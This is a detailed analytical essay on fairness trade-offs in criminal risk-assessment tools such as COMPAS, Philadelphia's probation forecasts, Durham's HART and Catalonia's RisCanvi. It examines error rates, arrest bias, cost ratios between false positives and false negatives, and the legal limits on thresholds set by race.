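1. The learner fits a model that minimises the weighted average of the groups' error rates.
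2. The regulator increases the weight of the groups with the highest error rates.
3. The learner fits a new model with the new weights, and the two repeat the process many times.
4. The final tool picks one of the learner's models at random each time it makes a prediction.

Diana and colleagues tested the method on 4,904 people in the Broward County data, with groups defined by race and by sex. Their minimax model had an error rate of about 32.5% in the worst-off group and as low as 29.5% in others. A model that equalised the error rates had rates of 38% to 39%, which was worse for every group, including the worst-off one. These results come from the same data used to fit the models, so both models might do less well on new defendants.

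The error rate in this comparison is the share of all predictions that were wrong, which treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. Applying minimax to false positive rates alone doesn't work, because a tool can reach zero in every group by flagging nobody. Diana and colleagues instead set a maximum false positive rate for all groups and minimise total errors within that limit. With no maximum, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37%. A maximum of 5% gave a total error rate of 39%, compared with 44% for a maximum of zero.

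Somebody still has to choose the maximum, and that choice depends on how bad each error is. But a maximum has an advantage over equality as a rule for courts, because a county can meet it by detaining fewer people from the group with the higher rate and never has a reason to jail more people from the other group to comply.

### Thresholds set by race in American law

Setting different thresholds for black and white defendants would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution restricts government decisions based on race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, to a policy that released a black defendant and detained an equally risky white one. They count this in favour of a single threshold.

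Strict scrutiny does not rule out every use of race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) cited university admissions, where the Supreme Court had accepted some racial preferences for the sake of diversity. In 2023, however, the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so that example would now give a county little support.

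Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than many people assume, and that the mistaken belief that it bans all racial classifications stops designers from making tools as accurate and fair as they could. This is mainly an argument for letting a tool use race to estimate risk, which is different from applying two thresholds to people with the same estimated risk. Hedden gives an example where using group membership to estimate risk seems unavoidable. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in Room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in Room B a 30% chance, only scores based on the room would be calibrated. In Broward County, permission to use race would have made little difference, since adding race did not improve Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model.

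A tool that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk, because women are less likely than men with similar criminal records to go on to commit a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women for this reason. This practice is meant to give equally risky men and women the same score, so it supports using a single threshold for both.

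A county could not avoid the problem by adjusting scores instead of the cut-off. Long points out that subtracting points from one group's scores has the same effect as raising that group's cut-off. Officials who knew about the adjustment might also undo it by correcting for it.

A black defendant who objects to the single threshold has less support in the law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many black employees and had little to do with the job. But the doctrine comes mostly from statutes on employment and housing, and it allows disparities that an employer can justify. A county could also argue that a threshold based on risk is closely related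 to the purpose of detention.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues list changes that would reduce wrongful detention without using race. A county could collect better data and so make fewer errors, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace jail with supervision in the community so that each false positive does less harm. None of these would guarantee equal false positive rates, but all could reduce the number of harmless black defendants in jail.

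Hedden's defence of fair predictions is also compatible with different thresholds for different groups. Someone who thinks a tool's scores are fair can still object to how courts use them, and Hedden mentions such thresholds as one possible response to injustice outside the tool.

### How people judge unequal performance

Researchers have begun to ask whether people see unequal performance as unfair when groups differ. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues surveyed people between November 2023 and January 2024 about an imaginary hospital that used AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B".

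Each of the 28 questions gave a different combination of two facts, sometimes leaving one or both unspecified. The first was how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately. The second was how much training data there was for each. Participants then rated three final models for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. If the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, for example, the choices were:

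- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to final models that treated the races equally. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the final model that kept the difference. Its lead over the model that gave both races the average accuracy was statistically significant, but its lead over the model that gave both races the higher accuracy was weaker.

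Participants' ratings also depended on how much training data there was for each race. When the race with more accurate predictions also had more data, ratings of the three models did not differ significantly. When that race had less data, participants more clearly favoured keeping the difference. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a gap more readily if they think one group is harder to predict, and less readily if they suspect the gap comes from unequal amounts of data.

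This reading is less secure because participants tended to rate the first model in the example above as less fair than leaving Race B at 78%, even though the model improves accuracy for Race B and leaves Race A no worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that the improvement was possible, or thought the question was about realism rather than fairness.

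The sample was small and unusual. Of 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers kept only 85 of the rest after checking for inattentive or inconsistent answers. They recruited through computer science mailing lists, student residences and data science groups on LinkedIn, and the participants' average age was about 30. They also analysed the ratings as if different people had rated each model, although the same people had rated all three.

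The study's questions did not cover false positives, thresholds or jail. Inaccurate cancer detection harms the patient, whereas a missed reoffender goes free and may harm someone else. The results are therefore weak evidence that the public would accept the gap ProPublica found.

A poll by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues came closer to the choice a court faces. They asked 144 Americans, selected to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, how a city should distribute free rides to court among people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. Black residents lived farther from court on average, so their rides cost more. In a simulation of such a city, the most efficient policy got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to black residents. Giving black residents half the rides got 710 more people to court.

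Only 19% of respondents chose the option that minimised total incarceration. The most popular choice was to match the racial make-up of the population, and many wanted to give black residents more than half of the rides. Most respondents were therefore willing to give up some efficiency for a different racial balance, at least when the loss was about 20 court appearances and nobody had to be detained.

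## When re-arrest stands in for reoffending

The error rates in the COMPAS dispute are based on new arrests, so anyone arrested again counts as a reoffender and everyone else as a non-reoffender. Both classifications can be wrong, because police never catch some people who commit crimes and sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) observe in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* that most tests for bias in risk tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, these tests can make a fair tool look biased or fail to detect bias in an unfair one.

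### How a perfect tool can look biased

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each include 40 people who reoffend, and a tool flags exactly those 40 in each group, so it makes no errors. Police then arrest 20 of the reoffenders in Group A and 30 in Group B, and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 20 | 30 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 20 | 10 |
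| Everyone with no new arrest | 80 | 70 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 25% | 14% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 50% | 75% |

An auditor using arrest records would conclude that the tool was unfair to Group A by both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's. But all 20 people recorded as false positives in Group A did reoffend and were not arrested for it.

Arrest records can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly, which is the goal of training on arrest records, would flag only the 20 people in Group A and the 30 in Group B whom police later caught. The records would show no errors in either group, although the tool would have missed half of Group A's reoffenders and a quarter of Group B's.

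Unequal chances of arrest also change what a cut-off means. Suppose a court flags anyone with at least a 30% chance of a new arrest. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in Group A, a 30% chance of arrest there means a 60% chance of reoffending. If they arrest three-quarters in Group B, it means a 40% chance of reoffending. By the threshold rule, the same cut-off then implies a cost ratio of about 0.67 for Group A and 1.5 for Group B.

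### Which offenders police catch

The evidence of unequal arrests is strongest for drug offences, which police often discover by looking for them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites survey data in which black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses a national survey that asks people about their own offences and arrests. Among men who reported drug offences or driving under the influence, black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

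Many researchers prefer to test risk tools on violent re-arrest because they consider it less distorted. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reasons. The racial make-up of violent offenders described in victim surveys roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Several studies of crimes known to police found that black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Police also have less freedom to overlook a violent crime than a minor one.

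Fogliato and colleagues then examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
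| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial gap comes from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area, and the rates were similar for black and white offenders within each place. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

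If the same pattern held in Broward County, some of the black defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives on the violence scale had committed violent crimes without being caught. The gap between false positive rates of 38% and 18% would then overstate the true difference. But Florida was not one of the 16 states, and a pattern that comes largely from differences between places may not exist within one county. The study also covers only crimes known to police, and victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

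Arrest rates differ even more by offence than by race. Because police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes, a tool trained on re-arrest will tend to underestimate the risk posed by people who commit rape. These false negatives are among the most harmful, and many never appear in the data.

### Hidden offences in a criminal record

Unequal arrests also affect the criminal records that go into a risk score. Zilka and colleagues calculated four widely used scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. They compared black and white people of the same sex, in the same broad age band and with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. On average, black people scored higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of the scale's range, depending on the score.

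Zilka and colleagues then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest. If police make an arrest for 5% of a group's drug offences, for example, ten arrests imply 200 offences, of which 190 are hidden. They assigned the hidden offences at random, weighted towards people with more arrests for the same type of crime. When they matched people on all offences instead of arrests, the racial gap in scores grew to between 4.5% and 10.7% of the range.

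Nobody observed these hidden offences, and the larger gap depends on the simulation's arrest rates, which came from national surveys rather than Harris County. When Zilka and colleagues multiplied the arrest rates for black people by five, the gaps roughly doubled. The study is therefore better evidence that matching people on arrests can conceal bias than of how much bias exists.

### If black and white defendants reoffended equally often

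Suppose that black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended at the same rate, but police caught fewer of the white reoffenders. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, used ProPublica's data to test whether the racial gaps in COMPAS's errors would then disappear. They assumed that police arrested no innocent people and, to keep the example simple, caught every black reoffender.

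For the two reoffending rates to match, about 12% of white defendants, or 295 people, must have reoffended without being caught. The error rates then depend on how COMPAS labelled those 295 people. The table shows the rates for three possibilities, calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
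| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All 295 labelled low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| The 295 labelled like other white reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All 295 labelled high risk | 5% | 37% | 94% |

White defendants still have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than black defendants in every case. If COMPAS labelled the uncaught reoffenders much as it labelled the others, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 21 percentage points to 29. This would also weaken Northpointe's defence, because a high-risk label would be correct for 77% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants.

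This assumes equal reoffending, which the data cannot confirm. If the assumption is true, unequal policing does not explain the disparity ProPublica found, and probably makes it look smaller than it is.

### People whose outcomes are missing

Arrest records also cannot show what people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because judges' decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits the problem's formal statement partly to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others.

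Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge jails 60 of them and releases 40, of whom 16 are re-arrested, so the recorded rate is 40%. If all 100 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 16%, if none of the 60 were re-arrested, to 76%, if all of them were. Judges try to jail the more dangerous defendants and may know things the score leaves out, such as a recent threat. If they choose well, the recorded rate is lower than the rate would have been for the whole group.

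Judges' standards can also make a fair score look biased. If a judge jails black defendants on weaker evidence of danger, the black defendants who go free will tend to be safer than the white defendants who go free with the same score. They will have fewer new arrests, so the score will seem to overstate black defendants' risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge sets bail but the defendant may not pay it, so whose outcomes are missing depends partly on who can pay.

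Studies based on bail rotas help to supply the missing outcomes, because lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed. They don't help with defendants whom every judge would jail, or who are legally ineligible for bail. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes statistically, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method depends on assumptions nobody can verify. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer methods for this problem, which arises because the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

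Because ProPublica followed people for two years outside jail, many detained defendants have a recorded outcome. But that outcome reflects what they did after jail, and being jailed may have made a new arrest more likely, as it did in Philadelphia and Miami. If jail pushed a defendant rated high-risk into crime, ProPublica would count that person as a true positive.

### Barenstein's correction by race

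ProPublica's follow-up error, which inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, also changed the figures for each race, as Barenstein calculated.

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New arrests among people labelled low risk | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
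| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The correction barely changes ProPublica's main finding but matters more for Northpointe's argument. The gap in predictive value still favours black defendants, but it widens from about four points to six and becomes clearly statistically significant. Slightly more than half of the high-risk labels given to white defendants turn out to be wrong.

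Barenstein could correct this error because the dataset includes the date of each COMPAS assessment, but it has no record of crimes that police never discovered.

### Whether fairness makes predictions less accurate

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai argue that if arrests are a poor measure of crime, estimates of the downsides of fairness requirements may be wrong too. These include Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate that equal false positive rates would increase violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness requirement can make a model worse at predicting arrests, but argue that if arrests are racially biased, the same requirement may make it no worse at predicting crime, and possibly better.

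They first estimated the effect of race on 60,789 COMPAS scores. They gave more weight to under-represented kinds of people, matched similar people, and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares people within many small groups of similar people. Depending on the method, black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but they don't list it among their variables, which include age, sex, marital status and custody status. Their estimates may therefore attribute to race some differences that come from people's criminal records, so they do not establish that race caused the higher scores.

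Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next trained their own model to predict whether COMPAS had given someone a high score. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that common AI models amplify racial bias. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can widen a gap between groups by itself. If 60% of one group and 30% of another have high scores, and a model has no information that distinguishes people within each group, the most accurate prediction is a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The result is a reason to be cautious about such predictions, but they did not test COMPAS itself.

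They then required the model to satisfy statistical parity, so that it flagged similar shares of black people and others. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for black people and from 82% to 78% for others. These percentages don't match the article's counts of re-arrests, and seem to measure agreement with COMPAS's labels instead. If so, they don't measure how much the parity requirement reduced accuracy in predicting re-arrest, let alone crime.

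The counts of re-arrests are more useful, but the article defines its terms inconsistently. It first defines a false positive as someone wrongly labelled high risk, but its conclusion defines it as a high-risk person wrongly labelled low risk. Only the later definition fits the tables. They contain 803 "positives" among 1,244 people, or 65%, which is close to the 64% of people in Barenstein's corrected data who had no new arrest. "Positive" must therefore mean having no new arrest. The table below uses the usual meanings instead.

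| | Black, most accurate model | Black, parity model | Others, most accurate model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| False negatives | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| True positives | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| True negatives | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

The parity model flagged only 23 of the 1,244 people, so it wrongly flagged almost no black people, though a reader who relied on the early definition would think it wrongly flagged many more. In both groups, it missed about 95% of the people with a new arrest. Its labels matched the arrest records for 66% of people, compared with 74% for the most accurate model and 65% for a rule that labels everyone low risk.

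The parity model avoided 87 false positives and added 190 false negatives. On these records, its errors do less total harm only if r is below about 0.46, that is, if missing a reoffender is less than half as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

A second experiment supports the article better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to equalize error rates instead, and accuracy against re-arrest fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. False positives fell from 141 to 39, while false negatives rose from 151 to 261. Accuracy barely changed because it counts both kinds of error equally, but the new model flagged only about half as many people. Its error rates were also still unequal, with false negative rates of 51% for black people and 72% for others.

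The article reports similar results for Hispanic people, but the tables for those results classify 731 of the 1,244 people as Hispanic. In Barenstein's corrected data, black and white defendants make up 85% of the total, so at most 15% could be Hispanic.

### What the data can show about crime

None of these tables includes a measure of true offending, so they cannot show whether either fairness requirement made predictions of crime more accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a requirement could correct too much or too little for bias in arrests.

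Their argument holds only if a large number of the arrests were wrongful. The parity model flagged 204 fewer black people than the most accurate model, a net reduction of 143 people with a new arrest and 61 without one. For the parity model to be no less accurate about reoffending in this group, at most half of the 204 could have reoffended. Even if none of the 61 had, at least 41 of the 143 people with an arrest would have to be innocent. It would not be enough for police to catch black offenders more often than white ones, because those caught would still have reoffended.

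A better reply for Cofone and Khern-am-nuai is that courts care mainly about violent crime. Someone re-arrested for drug possession would then count as a non-reoffender, and so might many of the 143. ProPublica's data include violent re-arrests, so researchers could test this, though accuracy would be a poor measure for such a rare outcome.

### How far arrest gaps reflect offending

The opposing view is that black people's higher arrest rates partly reflect higher rates of offending. For violent crime, victims' descriptions of offenders match arrest records, which supports this view. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that no evidence shows a significantly higher rate of offending among black people, and that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. But if the data are that poor, they also cannot show that offending rates are equal.

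The article also cites research that found no racial difference in violent crime after accounting for poverty and neighbourhood conditions. This helps explain why offending rates might differ and is a good reason not to treat race as the cause. But it doesn't show that the rates are the same without those adjustments, and a risk tool predicts what people will do whatever the cause.

Some of the evidence for biased arrests is also weaker than the article suggests. It cites a study by Lantz and Wenger for the claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest black people as white people for an offence. But according to Fogliato and colleagues' study of violent arrests, Lantz and Wenger found that incidents with black offenders were less likely overall to lead to an arrest, and that when a black person and a white person offended together, the black person was slightly more likely to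 be arrested.

Still, the match between victims' reports and arrests holds only on average and only for violent crime. Most arrests are for less serious offences, and there is strong evidence that drug offences are policed unequally. Bias in arrests is therefore a more serious objection to COMPAS's general recidivism scale, which counts almost any new arrest, than to its violence scale.

Some researchers measure reoffending by convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* does so because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. This reduces the effect of wrongful arrests, but courts rarely convict people who were never arrested, so unequal arrests still affect the results. Detention also makes conviction more likely, so a court's decision to jail someone can make that person look like a reoffender.

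Developers can also reduce the distortion by leaving some information out of a model. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes per arrest, and so may be less likely to reoffend, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would therefore worsen its predictions of crime, but a developer who tested the model only on arrest records would keep the neighbourhood in because it improves predictions of arrest.

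## How tools, judges and laws have set the trade-off

Users of any risk tool must choose a cut-off, but they seldom say how they weighed false positives against false negatives. Russell looked at validation reports, which are meant to check that a tool works, and found that they typically use AUC or simple correlations to measure its performance. For instance, a long-term validation of a youth screening tool in New York gives AUCs but no false positive or false negative rates. Russell chose examples rather than surveying every report, so the examples don't show exactly how common this omission is.

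Default software settings also imply a cost ratio. In scikit-learn, a popular package that Russell describes, the default r is 1. Another setting, called "balanced", weights each outcome in inverse proportion to how often it occurs. That makes r equal to (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate, and the threshold probability equal to p. With a base rate of 45%, r is about 1.2. For a crime that one person in a hundred commits, r is 99, so a developer who chose "balanced" because it sounds neutral would be treating one missed offender as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

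A few developers have asked an agency for a number instead. The best-documented cases come from Philadelphia and from Durham in England.

### Murder forecasts in Philadelphia

In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes a model that identifies people likely to be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. The department planned to concentrate supervision and services on them, and did not intend to use the forecasts to send anyone back to prison.

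The researchers asked administrators how bad each kind of error would be. The administrators thought missing a future killer would be very bad. A false alarm did not trouble them much, because it meant more attention for someone who was likely to commit other serious crimes anyway. When pressed for a number, they broadly agreed that missing a future killer was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The model was a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are under 23, and is built from a different random sample of past cases. The model predicts the outcome that most trees predict. Only 322 of the 30,000 people in the training data had been charged with murder or attempted murder, so a method that treats all errors alike will predict a charge for almost nobody. A logistic regression flagged only two people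 and was wrong about one. Berk and colleagues therefore sampled charged and uncharged people separately for each tree, and adjusted the two sample sizes by trial and error until there were about ten false positives for every false negative.

On 33,190 cases kept aside for testing, the model produced 2,193 false positives and 198 false negatives, a ratio of 11 to 1. It flagged 147 of the 345 people who were later charged. About 6% of the people it flagged were later charged, compared with 1% of everyone in the test.

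The administrators had given a ratio for how bad the two kinds of error were, but the researchers matched it with a ratio of how many of each the model made. The difference reverses the verdict on the model. If missing a killer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model's 2,193 false alarms and 198 missed killers add up to 2,193 + (10 × 198), or 4,173 units of harm. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 killers, for a total of 10 × 345, or 3,450. By the administrators' own standard, the department would have done better to ignore the forecasts. Acting on them does less harm than flagging nobody only if r is above about 15.

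The model may deserve a more favorable assessment. Fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seem to have led to an arrest, so some of the false positives may have been killers whom police never caught. If the flagged group contained as many uncaught offenders as charged ones, the break-even value of r would fall to about 7. The administrators may also have set r too low. If extra supervision helps the people who receive it, a false positive does very little harm and r should be much higher than 10. The administrators raised no concerns about results based on any ratio between 7 and 12, which suggests that 10 was a round number rather than a considered estimate.

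### How ten became 2.6

The department then wanted a forecast for every new probation case. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the tool the department began using in March 2009, which was also a random forest. It sorts people into three groups. High means the tool forecasts that within two years the person will be charged with at least one serious offence, such as murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. Moderate means it forecasts only lesser offences, and Low means it forecasts no new offences.

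The department's leaders again said that missing a serious offender was ten times worse than supervising somebody too closely. The resulting model put far more people in the High group than officers could supervise. The department had worked out that it could handle about 15% of its caseload at that level, so the researchers built more versions until the High group was within that limit. The final ratio was about 2.6.

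The leaders changed the ratio from 10 to 2.6 because of staffing, not because robbery had become less harmful to victims or close supervision more harmful to probationers. As they grew more comfortable with large High caseloads, they let the High group grow from 12% of cases under the first model to 14.9% under the third, measured on the same set of older cases. A jail similarly lowers its threshold for detention when it fills every new cell.

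Staffing also affected what counted as an error. The department left burglary and simple assault out of its definition of serious crime partly because including them would have made the High group too big. It limited the follow-up to two years because a five-year period would also have made the group too big. Of the people who began probation in 2001 and were rated High by the third model, 45% were charged with a new serious offence within eight years. Some of the tool's false positives were therefore people who offended after the two-year period ended.

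The third model's results for 119,935 cases include 11,700 false positives, 4,468 false negatives and 7,112 true positives for the High group. There are 2.6 false positives for each false negative, which Barnes and Hyatt interpret as meaning that a false negative is about two and a half times as costly as a false positive. Berk and colleagues infer relative costs from error counts in the same way in their 2017 paper on fairness. Following these forecasts is better than treating everybody alike if a false negative is between about 1.6 and 21.6 times as costly as a false positive.

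This history probably explains the 2.6 at the lower end of Chouldechova's range, for which she cited an article about Philadelphia's tool. The figure is very likely the count ratio that suited Philadelphia's probation staff. In a journal article on the tool (Office of Justice Programs copy), Hyatt recalls having to determine "precisely how much more costly" it was to miss a serious offender.

The balance of errors also did not hold for other cases. The third model identified 61% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence in the data used to build it, but 35% in the 2001 cases. The 2001 cases were older than any in the building data, which may have made them harder to predict. Still, an agency that had agreed to miss about four in ten serious offenders would have missed more than six in ten.

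### HART and the 98% figure

Researchers installed a similar tool at Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. They built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from about 104,000 past custody events. It has 509 decision trees and uses the same three risk groups as Philadelphia's tool. Custody officers saw its forecast when deciding what to do with a newly arrested person.

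Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on all 14,882 of the Durham police force's custody events from 2013. The force had decided how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and the researchers built that choice into the model. HART made 2.8 high-risk false positives for every false negative in the data used to build it, and 2.2 in the 2013 cases. The ratio changed, even though the force still weighed the errors the same way, because the tool was less accurate on new cases and recorded violence and sexual offences were rising in Durham.

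Urwin writes that the force could be 98% sure that "the worst-case scenario will not happen". The worst case is that someone HART rates Low goes on to commit a serious offence. In 2013, 108 people did so, or 2.4% of everyone rated Low. HART rated another 726 serious reoffenders Moderate, so 834 of the 1,765 people who went on to commit a serious offence, or 47%, were not in the High group. Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators, as in the COMPAS dispute.

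The 47% matters more for the decision HART informed. People who completed Durham's rehabilitation programme, Checkpoint, avoided prosecution. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, people rated Moderate were eligible and people rated High were not. The important boundary was therefore between Moderate and High. A false negative there meant offering rehabilitation to someone who later committed a serious crime, and a false positive meant denying it to someone who did not. Urwin's figures for 2013 include 1,822 of these false positives.

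| | Philadelphia, murder | Philadelphia, all probation cases | HART, 2013 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who weighed the errors | Probation administrators | Probation leaders | Police force |
| False positives | 2,193 | 11,700 | 1,822 |
| False negatives | 198 | 4,468 | 834 |
| True positives | 147 | 7,112 | 931 |
| False positives per false negative | 11 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Flagging beats flagging nobody if r is above | 15 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

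In the last two rows, Philadelphia's probation tool has a higher ratio of false positives to false negatives than HART but needs a lower r to be worth using, because a larger share of the people it flags are serious reoffenders.

Fair Trials, a campaign group, obtained figures showing that Durham used HART on 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, and that about 15% of its assessments were High. It also compares HART's 53.8% accuracy in a later study to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair because HART has three categories, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. But 53.8% still isn't a strong result, because forecasting Moderate for everyone would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. The force said it stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements.

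### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk that they will return to prison within five years of release to serve a new sentence, a narrower outcome than re-arrest. Staff consider the estimate when advising on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation.

For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of this outcome into a program. The program produced records for about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. Singh and Castillo trained new models on the earlier releases and tested everything on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison.

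The deployed tool wrongly labelled as dangerous 5% of the people who did not come back (its false positive rate) and missed 84% of those who did (its false negative rate). An outside audit had already criticised its high false negative rate.

Singh and Castillo compared RisCanvi with three alternatives. The first was a single points system, which adds a whole number of points for each fact about a prisoner. The second was CatBoost, a more complex method that the audit had recommended. The third, which they favour, was to build many points systems and give each prisoner the lowest score from any of them. The table converts their error rates into approximate numbers of people and shows the values of r for which each option has the lowest total cost.

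| | False positive rate | False negative rate | False positives | False negatives | Cheapest option if r is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as deployed | 5% | 84% | 69 | 460 | 0.8 to 1.04 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 28% | 31% | 371 | 170 | 1.04 to 2.4 |
| Single points system | 43% | 17% | 574 | 93 | never |
| CatBoost | 47% | 12% | 623 | 66 | 2.4 to 10.8 |

Replacing RisCanvi with the lowest-risk policy adds about 300 false positives and removes about 290 false negatives. It therefore reduces total harm if r is above about 1.04, meaning that missing someone who will return to prison is more than about 4% worse than wrongly labelling someone who will not. Accuracy barely changes, from 71.5% for RisCanvi to 71.2% for the new policy, because it weights the two kinds of error equally (r = 1) and the changes in their numbers nearly cancel out.

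Compared with the single points system, the lowest-risk policy removes about 200 false positives and adds about 77 false negatives, so it is better only if r, the harm of a false negative relative to a false positive, is below about 2.6. CatBoost is better than the lowest-risk policy when r is above 2.4. Someone who thinks a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive should prefer CatBoost, at least if they consider only these errors.

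Singh and Castillo's main measure, balanced accuracy, implies a cost ratio, though they do not state one. It averages the share of reoffenders a tool catches and the share of non-reoffenders it clears. Because only 29% of people reoffend, weighting those shares equally is the same as setting r at about 2.4. At that value, the lowest-risk policy and CatBoost are practically tied, with balanced accuracies of 70.6% and 70.7%.

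The new models also reduced differences between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The largest gap in false positive rates was 7.5 percentage points for RisCanvi and 0.5 points for the lowest-risk policy. The 0.5-point gap may be partly due to chance, since the same policy had a gap of 14.2 points on the training data.

### The case for the lowest score

Many different points systems can predict equally well overall and still give a particular prisoner different labels. Singh and Castillo collected 78 of them, all with errors within about one percentage point of the best they had found. All 78 gave the same label to nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Most of those who got different labels were close to the cut-off. Under the lowest-risk policy, a person is labelled low risk if at least one of the 78 systems gives that label.

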